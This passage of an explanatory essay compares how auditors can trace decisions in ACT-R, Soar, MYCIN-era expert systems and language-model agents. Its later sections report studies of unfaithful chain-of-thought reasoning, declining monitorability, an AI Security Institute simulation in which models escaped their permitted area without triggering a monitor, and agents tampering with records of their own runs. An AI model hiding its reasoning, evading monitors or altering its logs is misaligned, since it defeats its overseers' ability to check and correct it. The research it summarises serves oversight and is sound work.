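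The memory is meant to work this way. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson explain in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R* that ACT-R favours useful knowledge, which is usually, but not necessarily, true. A designer could have the rule request a limit marked "current", which would help unless the designer has also switched on partial matching. Partial matching lets memory return an item that only resembles the request. The item loses some activation for each mismatch but can still be retrieved. In one of their examples, a program that has to count three letters on from D retrieves the answer for B.

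Memory can even account for all of an agent's improvement. Taatgen and colleagues describe a model of an experiment in which people ran a simulated sugar factory, choosing the number of workers each day to try to produce 9 tons. The model stores each day's result and has two rules for choosing the number of workers. One requests a stored day that resembles the present situation, and the other copies the number of workers from it. The model hit the target 9 times in the first 40 trials and 14 times in the next 40, close to the human participants' 8 and 15. The same two rules produced both good and bad decisions, so a list of the rules that fired would look much the same throughout. An auditor asking why the model hired eight workers on a given day would need to see the stored day it copied.

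### The same rule for different reasons

Noise affects retrieval as well as the choice of rule. With a noise setting of .25, which Taatgen and colleagues call typical, the agent would retrieve the old refund limit about 94% of the time if retrieval always succeeds. With utilities of 6 and 5, it then approves 88% of the claims where it has retrieved the old limit. Overall, it approves about 83% of claims for 40 from customers with an earlier claim and refers 17%.

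These referrals have two explanations. In about 6% of all cases, memory returns the new limit, the approval rule does not match, and REFER REPEAT CLAIM is the only candidate. In another 11%, memory returns the old limit and both rules match, but noise puts referral ahead. The same rule fires and the customer gets the same answer in both groups, but only the first group follows from the shop's current limit. An auditor who counted rule names would put the two groups together.

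The random numbers also pass the test in the second audit question. The agent would have acted differently with different numbers, so the random numbers helped cause the action.

### Rules that absorb facts

ACT-R can also create new rules. Production compilation combines two rules that fired one after the other into a single rule with the effect of both. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a memory test in which participants learn to answer each word with a number. The model begins with two general rules. The first responds to a word on the screen by requesting its number from memory, and the second types whatever number comes back. When the word is "vanilla" and the number is 7, ACT-R builds a new rule: if the task is the memory test and the word is "vanilla", then type 7. This rule already contains the number, so when it fires later, the trace has no memory request or retrieval.

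In the refund agent, LOOK UP LIMIT and APPROVE SMALL REFUND could combine into a rule that approves any undecided claim of up to 50. If the shop then corrected the limit in memory, this rule would go on approving claims for 40. It would also fire before any limit had entered the retrieval buffer. REFER REPEAT CLAIM needs a limit there, so it would not be a candidate. An auditor would find a clear rule containing the number 50, but no sign that the number came from memory. The rule would also have no author to ask and no approval to check, so the auditor could not use the record to answer the fifth audit question, whether the rule was right and who authorised it.

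The change happens gradually. In the 2004 version, a new rule starts with an estimated chance of success of zero. Each time ACT-R creates the same rule again, the estimate closes 5% of the remaining gap to the estimate for the first of the two original rules, so it takes 14 repetitions to get halfway. For a while, some decisions include a retrieval and others don't. In Anderson and colleagues' model of the radar task, compilation gradually replaced the step of looking up written instructions in memory, and the time between two keystrokes fell from 1.738 to .300 seconds. The faster program has less for an auditor to read. *Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change*, a study of a mobile health system, uses the same mechanism to explain how people form habits.

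Compilation has a limit that helps auditors. ACT-R does not combine two rules if the first makes the program perceive something that the second depends on. Anderson and colleagues point out that if it did, a model could hallucinate a word instead of reading it. If the refund agent reads the amount of each claim from a screen, the reading step stays in the trace however much the agent learns.

### Replaying a decision

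A defender of ACT-R can reply that all these influences can be inspected. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) lists six main parameters, including memory decay, the learning rate and the two noise settings. ACT-R has dozens of others, but researchers adjust them less often. It also keeps a utility for each rule and a history of use for each fact. Stocco and colleagues also point out that the next step depends, at least approximately, only on the program's present knowledge, buffers and parameters. Earlier claims affect that step only through the changes they made to this state. So an auditor with a complete copy of the present state can explain the next choice without reading the agent's whole history.

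The agent cannot supply all of this copy itself. Laird describes a "wall" between the data that rules can read and the numbers that ACT-R keeps about those data, such as utilities and activations. No rule can test these numbers or write them to a log, so the software around the agent has to save them. To replay a run exactly, it would need to store:

- the version of the software, all the parameters, and every rule in its original order, including rules that the agent compiled
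- the contents of the buffers, the state of each module and any requests still waiting for an answer
- every fact in memory, with the times of its uses
- the utility of every rule, and the rules that have fired since the last reward, with their times
- every later input and reward from outside, with its time
- the random numbers, or the seed and the position reached in the sequence

An auditor can then change one item and run the decision again. For example, both utilities are 5 when the next claim arrives after the first low reward. Suppose the logged noise is −.3 for approval and +.4 for referral. The totals are 4.7 and 5.4, so the agent refers the claim. If the auditor sets the utility of approval back to 6 and keeps the noise, the totals are 5.7 and 5.4, and the agent approves the claim. The low reward on the earlier claim was therefore one of the causes of the referral. Storing the noise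 for each rule is safer than relying on the seed, because a changed run may use the random numbers in a different order.

An auditor can also use the stored numbers to check the log itself. Stocco and colleagues explain how to calculate the probability of each choice in a sequence while making the model follow the choices a person actually made. Some teaching software already tracks students this way. If the refund agent's log implied an 88% chance of approval for each of 100 identical claims, but the agent had approved only 50, the auditor would know the log was wrong or incomplete.

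Without such records, an investigator has to infer the mechanism from behaviour. Stocco and colleagues did this for people who guessed whether the number on a hidden card was above or below 5. They compared a model that retrieves an earlier guess and its result from memory with one that learns utilities for two rules, one for each answer. For one participant, who made 64 guesses, the probability that the utility model was the better explanation was .996, assuming both models were equally likely beforehand. This is strong evidence, but it required a statistical comparison, whereas with an ACT-R agent an investigator can check the log to see whether a retrieval took place.

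An auditor can in principle replay a neural network's calculation as well as ACT-R's, if someone has saved the network's weights, inputs and random numbers. ACT-R's advantage is that the auditor can make a change between runs and know what it means, such as replacing the refund limit of 50 with 30 or undoing the effect of one reward on one rule. A network usually has no single weight that stands for the refund limit.

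The claim that each action has one inspectable cause is therefore only partly right. One can call the firing of a rule on particular buffer contents the triggering cause of an action, and ACT-R's trace reliably records which rule that was. The full history also includes whatever made that rule win and put those contents in the buffers: earlier rewards, earlier uses of a fact, random numbers, and the work of whoever wrote the rules. The trace contains little of this, but an auditor seldom needs all of it. For a refund under an outdated limit, it may be enough to know when the agent used each of the two limits.

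### Soar and decisions without a single rule

Soar, the other program in Laird's comparison, is a production system that can fire more than one rule at a time. Allen Newell's research group at Carnegie Mellon University first developed it. Laird, who leads the work today, says its main purpose is to build general AI agents.

A Soar agent acts by choosing an operator, a possible step such as "refer the claim". *Score* (2023) describes five phases in each cycle: input, elaboration, decision, application and output. During elaboration, every rule that matches fires in parallel. These rules can add information to memory and suggest operators, but they cannot change what is already in memory. When no more rules can fire, Soar chooses one operator. More rules then fire in parallel to carry it out.

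A Soar version of the refund agent might have one rule that proposes approval, another that proposes referral, and a third that ranks referral above approval for customers with an earlier claim. When all three fire, Soar selects referral. Without the rule that proposes referral, it would approve the claim. Without the ranking rule, it would have no basis for choosing. The referral depends on both rules, so neither is the whole cause. If a fourth rule also ranked referral higher because of a fraud warning, deleting only one of the ranking rules would not change the decision, and the auditor would have to delete both to see that the ranking mattered.

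Even so, Soar can show more clearly than ACT-R why the agent did not take an alternative. In Soar, the reason for preferring referral is in the text of a rule, whereas ACT-R has only a utility of 5 against one of 6. Some of Soar's ranking rules also have utilities, which it learns from rewards, but the choice is still easy to inspect. Marinier's *Debugging guidance* describes a command that lists the proposed operators, the preferences for each and its probability of selection. The same command can show which rule or rules created any item in memory.

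When Soar reaches an impasse, meaning it cannot continue, it records the reason. Laird lists three kinds of impasse: no rule proposes an operator, the agent lacks the knowledge to choose among several, or it lacks the knowledge to carry out the one it has chosen. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace for solving the problem, and runs the same cycle there. Without its ranking rule, the refund agent would reach an impasse between approval and referral. It could then examine the customer's record in the substate and return a preference for referral.

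Soar can turn such a solution into a new rule by a process called chunking, which is off unless someone enables it. (A chunk in Soar is a learned rule, not an item in a buffer as in ACT-R.) The manual page, Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a rule fires, Soar records the items that it matched and the items that it created, with links to the earlier firings that produced the matched items.
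2. When a rule in the substate produces a result for the original problem, Soar follows these links backwards from the result.
3. It stops at items that were already part of the original problem. These become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action.
4. It replaces specific values with variables where the reasoning did not depend on them, and keeps restrictions such as "less than the limit".

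This last step can greatly reduce the number of rules someone has to review. An arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules in an older version of Soar and only 8 in a newer version that generalises better.

Like compilation in ACT-R, chunking shortens later traces, because a single new rule can replace hundreds of firings. But the links show which firings the new rule depended on, and Soar has a tool that can keep these links for later inspection. They are useful evidence of where a rule came from, although they don't establish that anyone approved it. The manual also has a clear test of correctness. If the new rule is blocked, the agent should repeat the original reasoning and reach the same result. An auditor can run this test on any learned rule that seems doubtful.

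The links are not always complete. Some rules fire because an item is absent from the substate. According to the Soar manual, chunking ignores such a condition because it cannot determine why the item was missing. By default, it also leaves out the reasons for preferring one operator to another within the substate. Suppose the refund agent preferred approval there because the claim had no fraud warning. The new rule might then approve similar claims without checking for a warning. Users can set Soar to include these reasons, but the resulting rules apply to fewer situations.

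ACT-R both keeps its state explicit and fires only one rule per cycle, while Soar does only the first. Firing one rule per cycle gives each action a single named trigger, which an auditor can test by deleting that rule. In Soar, the auditor has to consider several rules together, which is more work but still feasible because the facts, options and preferences are all explicit. Without explicit state, the auditor could not work out what the agent would have done with a different limit or without a fraud warning. The case for easier audits therefore depends more on explicit state than on firing one rule at a time. The saved state has to include the utilities, activations and random numbers that the rules cannot read.

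## What did expert systems show about explaining decisions by rules?

An auditor who can replay every step of a program still has to judge whether its rules were right, which is the fifth audit question. Builders of expert systems faced this problem in the 1970s, because doctors were unlikely to follow a program's advice without knowing the reasons for it. Davis and King thought that stating a rule should be enough to explain an action. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on treating infections, explained its actions this way. The explanations were accurate, but an attempt to teach medical students with the same rules showed that the explanations left out a lot.

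### WHY and HOW

ACT-R and Soar begin with the contents of memory and find the rules that match. MYCIN began with a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection, and tried the rules that could achieve it. Each clause in a rule's condition could become a new goal, for which MYCIN tried further rules or asked the doctor a question. Many conclusions were uncertain, so MYCIN gave each one a certainty factor, a number where 1 meant definite.

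Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces part of a consultation about J. Smith, a patient with bacterial meningitis. MYCIN asked whether Smith was a compromised host, meaning a person with weakened defences against infection. Before answering, the doctor typed WHY three times. Each time, MYCIN cited the next rule in the chain that had led to the question:

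- Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, a type of steroid drug.
- Rule 543: if the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

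The doctor then answered no. MYCIN used Rules 343 and 395 to conclude that Smith had not received corticosteroids, so Rule 543 could not apply. In the question session after the consultation, the doctor asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids. MYCIN identified the false clause in Rule 543, along with the rule that had established it was false and the question that rule relied on.

MYCIN interpreted WHY narrowly, as a request for the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule would help settle. It answered HOW by tracing a conclusion back to its sources. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes another consultation, in which a doctor asked how MYCIN knew two facts about an organism. MYCIN attributed one to Rule 027 and the other to the doctor's answer to question 11.

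Both commands drew on a record that MYCIN built as it ran. For each goal, the record listed any question MYCIN had asked the doctor, every rule it had tried, and why any of those rules had failed. The default ACT-R trace omits rules that did not fire, so MYCIN's record was more useful for answering the question about alternatives. The wording of MYCIN's explanations also stayed true to its rules. The rules used a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so changing a rule automatically changed its explanation.

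An auditor can answer the first two audit questions well from a record like this, which lists the facts the program used and the rules that turned them into advice. The record can also help the auditor check whether those facts were true. In Smith's case, nobody entered that the patient was not taking steroids. MYCIN inferred it from the doctor's general judgement about the patient's defences. If the doctor had overlooked a prescription, the record would have contained a false statement about steroids, but an auditor could have traced the error to that judgement.

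### A rule without its reason

One of MYCIN's rules puzzled William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975. The rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients younger than 7. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls understanding every word of the rule but not why it was correct. Clancey later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. GUIDON could show students which rule applied but could not justify it, because MYCIN did not contain the justification.

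The reason is that tetracycline settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can tell when to break the rule. If a child may die of an infection and tetracycline is the drug that would help, discoloured teeth are the lesser harm. An auditor can't recognise such a case from a trace that correctly names the tetracycline rule. Clancey gives the age limit as 8 in the 1983 paper and 7 in the 1993 one, and a reader couldn't tell from the rule which is right. Someone who knew the reason could at least look up when the permanent teeth finish forming.

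Leaving out the reason for a rule had a practical basis. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same for almost every patient, so an experienced doctor does not need to go through them. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) also describes programs that reasoned in very small steps as usually too slow for large practical problems. Systems built from experts' explicit knowledge mostly relied on ready-made tactics instead.

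Rules that record associations without their causes can fail when circumstances change. Clancey gives the example of a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, which patients normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley in California. One year, unusual winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the disease appeared there. A program with only the usual associations between travel and disease could not make sense of these cases, but a doctor who knew how people caught the disease could.

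The certainty factors are hard to check for a related reason. According to Clancey, the numbers in rules about causes generally mix the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A dangerous organism could therefore warrant a higher number than its frequency alone would justify. In Rule 543, *E. coli* has a certainty factor of .4. If hospital records showed that it caused fewer than 40% of such infections, an auditor still could not conclude that the rule was wrong, because its authors did not record how much of the .4 came from each consideration.

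### The order of clauses and rules

In logic, the order of clauses joined by "and" makes no difference. It made a difference in MYCIN, because the program took up the clauses in turn, and each one could start a search or lead to a question. Rule 535, for example, says that alcoholism is evidence for certain causes of meningitis. Its five clauses require that

1. the infection is meningitis
2. only circumstantial evidence is available
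3. the meningitis is bacterial
4. the patient is older than 17
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

The first three clauses make MYCIN determine the general type of infection before it considers specific bacteria. The fourth stops it from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth contains the evidence the rule is about. All five look alike, so a reader cannot tell which express medical knowledge and which control the conversation.

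The order of the rules had even less meaning. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers depended only on when someone had entered each rule. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order completely arbitrary. In one consultation, MYCIN asked in quick succession about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, ear infections and burns. If a student wanted to know why one question came before another, there was no medical reason to give.

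The arbitrary order of MYCIN's rules was a more serious fault for a student than it would be for an auditor. MYCIN tried every rule that bore on a goal, so the order mostly affected the questions it asked and had little effect on its conclusions. In ACT-R, however, the order of rules in the file can decide the action by breaking a tie.

Clancey distinguished three kinds of knowledge that rules like these leave unstated. Rule 543, on steroids, has all three behind it:

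- Strategy is the plan for ordering goals. Here the plan is to look for facts that widen the range of possible causes.
- Structure is the classification that connects the plan to particular rules. Steroids belong with the things that make a patient a compromised host, and the three bacteria belong with the unusual causes of meningitis.
- Support is the reason to believe the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

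An auditor needs to know the program's strategy to explain why it pursued one possibility before another, and the support for a rule to judge whether the rule was right. Clancey could identify these gaps in MYCIN's rules only because the rules were explicit. He notes in the same paper that writing medical knowledge as explicit rules allowed people to examine and improve it.

### Attempts to record the reasons

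Clancey's NEOMYCIN was a reorganised version of MYCIN that put strategy into separate rules that do not mention particular diseases. One rule is to pursue any unusual causes of the suspected disease, which the program looks up in a separate classification. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, gives the example of a user asking why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently. With these rules, NEOMYCIN can answer that it is completing the picture by looking into the patient's medical history.

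This fixed much of the problem with strategy, but some of it recurred in the strategy rules. They also have an order, and Clancey acknowledges that part of it was arbitrary because no theory determined what it should be. NEOMYCIN did not address support, the reasons behind the rules, and Clancey found no representation of those reasons in any of the expert systems covered by the 1983 paper. The work also showed that recovering a design later is laborious, since it took many hours of consultation with MYCIN's original authors to work out what its clauses and rules were for.

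A simple way to support a rule is to store a brief written justification with it. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes an experimental program that did this. A note about teeth would have answered Clancey's question about tetracycline. But the program does not use the note when it makes a decision, so someone could raise the age limit to 12 and leave the old note in place. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) raises this objection to any explanation that programmers write separately from the code.

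Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and keep a record of its reasons. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, applies the method to a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The earlier version could explain a question about calcium only by listing its goals: it was beginning therapy, which involved checking for sensitivity to the drug, which involved checking calcium. XPLAIN rebuilt major parts of the program in three steps:

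1. People supplied medical facts. For example, a high level of calcium in the blood makes parts of the heart more likely to disturb its rhythm, and so does digitalis.
2. They also supplied general principles for treatment. One was to reduce the dose if the patient has a condition that causes the same dangerous effect as digitalis.
3. An automatic program writer found the conditions that fitted the principle, wrote a check for each, and recorded which facts and principles it had used.

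The resulting program could give a medical reason when a user asked WHY. For a question about damage to the heart muscle, the reason was that such damage and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so the program would reduce the dose if the damage was present.

This is better evidence than a separate note, because the recorded reason helped to produce the code. If someone corrected a medical fact and ran the program writer again, the advice and its explanation would change together. The record therefore shows accurately how the rule came about, though the medical fact may be false. But it leaves some choices unexplained. In Swartout's example, a patient's calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of .25 by .8 and recommends .20. The medical reason explains why the dose should fall, but not why it should fall by a fifth or why the threshold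 is 11. The earlier program used a threshold of 10 and a factor of .75, and an auditor would need separate evidence to decide between the two versions.

XPLAIN could also hide steps that a doctor would find irrelevant, such as internal record-keeping. But an auditor should be able to see every step, since an error can occur in a hidden one.

By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt that a justification could be an objective account of why a rule is correct. In the later paper, he calls it a design rationale and argues that people can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. A useful rationale should explain what went wrong when people used the previous version of the rule. For the tetracycline rule, it might record that an earlier version had recommended the drug for a small child and a doctor had objected. An auditor could test this by running both versions on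 the child's case.

This is a sensible standard for records, and it helps show who authorised a rule, because it treats a rule as a change that particular people made for a particular purpose. Southwick describes a program called Joe that recorded who had entered each item of data and when, and designers could do the same for rules. But a history of changes doesn't replace the medical reason. A doctor deciding whether to break the tetracycline rule needs to know about the drug's effect on teeth, and the earlier complaint is useful only if it mentions that effect. A recorded reason doesn't prove that a rule is right, but it gives the auditor a claim to check.

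### Thousands of readable rules

Clancey noted in 1981 that MYCIN's rules were hard to change for anyone who had not written them. XCON had the same problem on a larger scale. Digital Equipment Corporation used this program, originally called R1, to work out which components a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. Customers could choose from so many options that most of the computers were one of a kind. Wright (1993) reports that XCON went into use in 1981 and cites the company's estimate that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company developed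 a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

Each rule may be easy to read while the effect of a change is hard to predict. For example, MYCIN used Rule 086 to guess whether an organism can grow in the presence of oxygen. The rule applies if a culture is more than two days old and no ordinary rule has reached a conclusion about oxygen. If someone adds a rule that draws a weak conclusion about oxygen from another test, Rule 086 will stop firing for patients to whom the new rule applies, although nobody has edited Rule 086 and the new rule does not mention it.

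A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but a plain list does not show which ones interact. A program can find the rules that read or change the same item in memory, but someone still has to know which interactions the rules' writers intended. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* describes a production system designed to be easier to maintain, partly because people can readily group its rules by function. Even if people understand every rule in a plain list, which only experiments could establish, they may not be able to foresee what the whole set will do.

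The meaning of a rule can also shift as other people add to the set. In MYCIN, the word "significant" came to cover both evidence of an infection and a culture free of contamination. The program could still give correct advice, because each rule's author only needed to connect some data to the conclusion they wanted to influence. But a reader could no longer tell from the word alone which meaning a rule relied on. Clancey first thought a better design would prevent this, but later concluded that it is inherent in how such systems change.

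An auditor who examines one decision can avoid much of this complexity, because the trace lists only the few rules that fired, but the yearly changes are harder to avoid. If changes fall on rules at random and half the rules change each year, a decision that used ten rules has only about one chance in a thousand that all ten are the same a year later. Suppose a customer complains that a computer arrived without a necessary cable. The auditor may find the rule that left the cable out in the trace, but also needs its wording on the day of the order and, to judge whether it was right, the reason for its latest change. If the recorded reason is that a new cabinet had a built-in connection, the auditor can inspect the cabinet. If nobody recorded a reason, the auditor has to find the person who made the change, who may not remember why.

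## How far can a learned policy be audited without rules?

Large rule sets such as XCON's are hard to keep track of, so it matters how much an auditor can find out without rules. Suppose the shop replaces its three refund rules with a language model. The model receives the customer's message, the refund limit and some tools, and its output determines which claims the shop pays. The shop can log all of the model's inputs and outputs. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers with access to the weights can analyse the model's calculation or fit a simpler program that imitates it.

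### Finding the faulty step in a log

An auditor can answer the first audit question, what the agent did and in what recorded state, from a complete log of inputs, tool calls and outputs. When a run goes wrong, the auditor also has to work out which entries mattered. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Finding that error is close to answering the second audit question, because it means working out what would have changed the outcome.

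In one study, three experts examined 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents took turns working on a task. They identified the agent and the step at fault in each failure. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers.

The language model GPT-4o did much worse than the experts. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it received the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it received the log one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for choosing a step at random. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), accuracy fell almost to zero.

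Newer models do better on the same material. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several GPT-5.6 and Claude models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the right step in 43 to 52% of the shorter logs (9 steps on average) and 25 to 39% of the longer ones (29 steps on average).

Auditing is difficult partly because a mistake may only become visible several steps later. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked the film in tenth place when comparing the lists at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The *DeFA* program maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards through this map. It found the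 exact step where the mistake occurred in 49 to 53% of the 184 failures from Zhang and colleagues, and in 76 to 80% of a newer set that researchers had produced by deliberately inserting errors. Inserted errors may be easier to recognise than ones that arise naturally.

Finding the step that caused a failure also depends heavily on what the log contains. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures along with the full input to each step, the agents' instructions and tools, and the design of the system. A language model that could search the full record found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the inputs and the information about the system. Chen, Wang and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from the outputs alone.

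All these scores depend on human labels, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that experts can disagree about them for good reasons. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the invention, provided that correcting it would have saved the run. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Nothing in the log determines which definition is right, so an auditor who wants to assign responsibility has to choose between them.

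### Replaying a run with one change

An auditor can avoid the labels by changing a step and running the agent again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this method on simulated office work for an online shop, including refunds. In a typical failure, an agent pays the wrong compensation because it has applied an outdated policy or missed an earlier refund. A second model receives the whole record, chooses one step, and proposes a different action for it. The test then goes as follows:

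1. The program restores the simulated shop to its state just before that step and checks that every earlier observation comes out exactly the same.
2. It carries out the proposed action and lets the original agent continue to the end. It does this five times, because the agent may act differently each time.
3. It does the same with the agent's original action, also five times.
4. It subtracts the second success rate from the first.

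If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the new action and one time out of five with the old one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Subtracting the old action's success rate accounts for agents that would have recovered on a second attempt anyway.

The researchers gave 13 models 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. The best model scored 51.3 points, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. Repairing failures is a more demanding test than matching labels. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work that found that always naming the last step would be right 67 to 96% of the time on existing tests.

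A successful repair may still miss the origin of the mistake. If the agent misread the policy at step 10 and paid the refund at step 40, a model can repair the run by correcting the payment without identifying the misreading. Replay also requires an environment that can be reset to an earlier state, so a real shop would have to simulate its payment and email systems and keep the same version of the language model available. Two-thirds of the failures in the test came from models with open weights, partly so that others could repeat the runs.

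The shop could test the model's inputs in the same way. Suppose a customer's message includes the sentence "Your colleague already approved this last week", and the model pays the claim. The auditor can delete the sentence and run the model on the rest of the input 100 times. If it pays 20 times without the sentence and 90 times with it, the sentence was one of the causes. The auditor can also change the refund limit if it is part of the model's instructions. A learned policy therefore allows some of the experiments that an explicit memory makes possible, but only for causes that are in the input and that the auditor thinks of testing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) extends the idea to the agent's own steps by drawing a step again from the same model and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. The paper checks the method against artificial data with known causes.

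### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading the language model's reasoning would be a quicker way to learn why it paid the claim, but that reasoning is more output from the same network and can omit something that affected the decision. It can look like MYCIN's answer to WHY, but MYCIN built its answers from the rules it had used.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) took this method from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time,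 and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 70% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90%. The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Share of reasoning texts that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
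| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

The sentence about a colleague's approval resembles the hints at the top of the table, which the models acknowledged least often. It is also the kind of influence a refund auditor would most want to know about.

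These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A different automatic classifier put the overall rate in the same texts at 83% instead of 70%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's tests, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible change in the model, and a classifier that counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement. An auditor therefore cannot apply a model's published rate to a refund agent.

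The auditor also needs the full reasoning, not just the reply to the customer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, hints appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Even a clear acknowledgement doesn't show how much a hint contributed or whether the reasoning left out something else.

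### Why written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Until recently there were good reasons to expect written reasoning to remain useful. A model that can solve a hard problem only by writing out the steps has to write down some of its real calculation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that training by rewards had not made reasoning much harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

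Both of these supports have weakened in the newest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system that misbehaves (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

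One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and reached a similar estimate, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Most refund decisions need far less thought, so such a model could make them without written reasoning, and the text beside a decision may have had no part in producing it.

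Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the decline to continue. They found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that reward-based training and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning.

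AISI's results also suggest that even a complete list of actions can fail to show what an agent was doing. In a simulation, models tried to get outside the area where they had permission to work, while an automatic monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, which had its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of the runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every attempt that needed the most complicated actions. An auditor would also have more time than an automatic monitor.

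Written reasoning is still useful evidence. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, and that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. AISI also considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. An auditor can use the reasoning to decide what to test. If it mentions the colleague's approval, for example, the auditor can delete that sentence and run the model again. The auditor learns very little from reasoning that mentions nothing unusual.

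### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to the weights can try to trace the calculation directly. One method is the attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps inside a network that led to one output. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The method has four stages:

1. The researchers train a second, more readable network to reproduce part of the original's calculations. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas".
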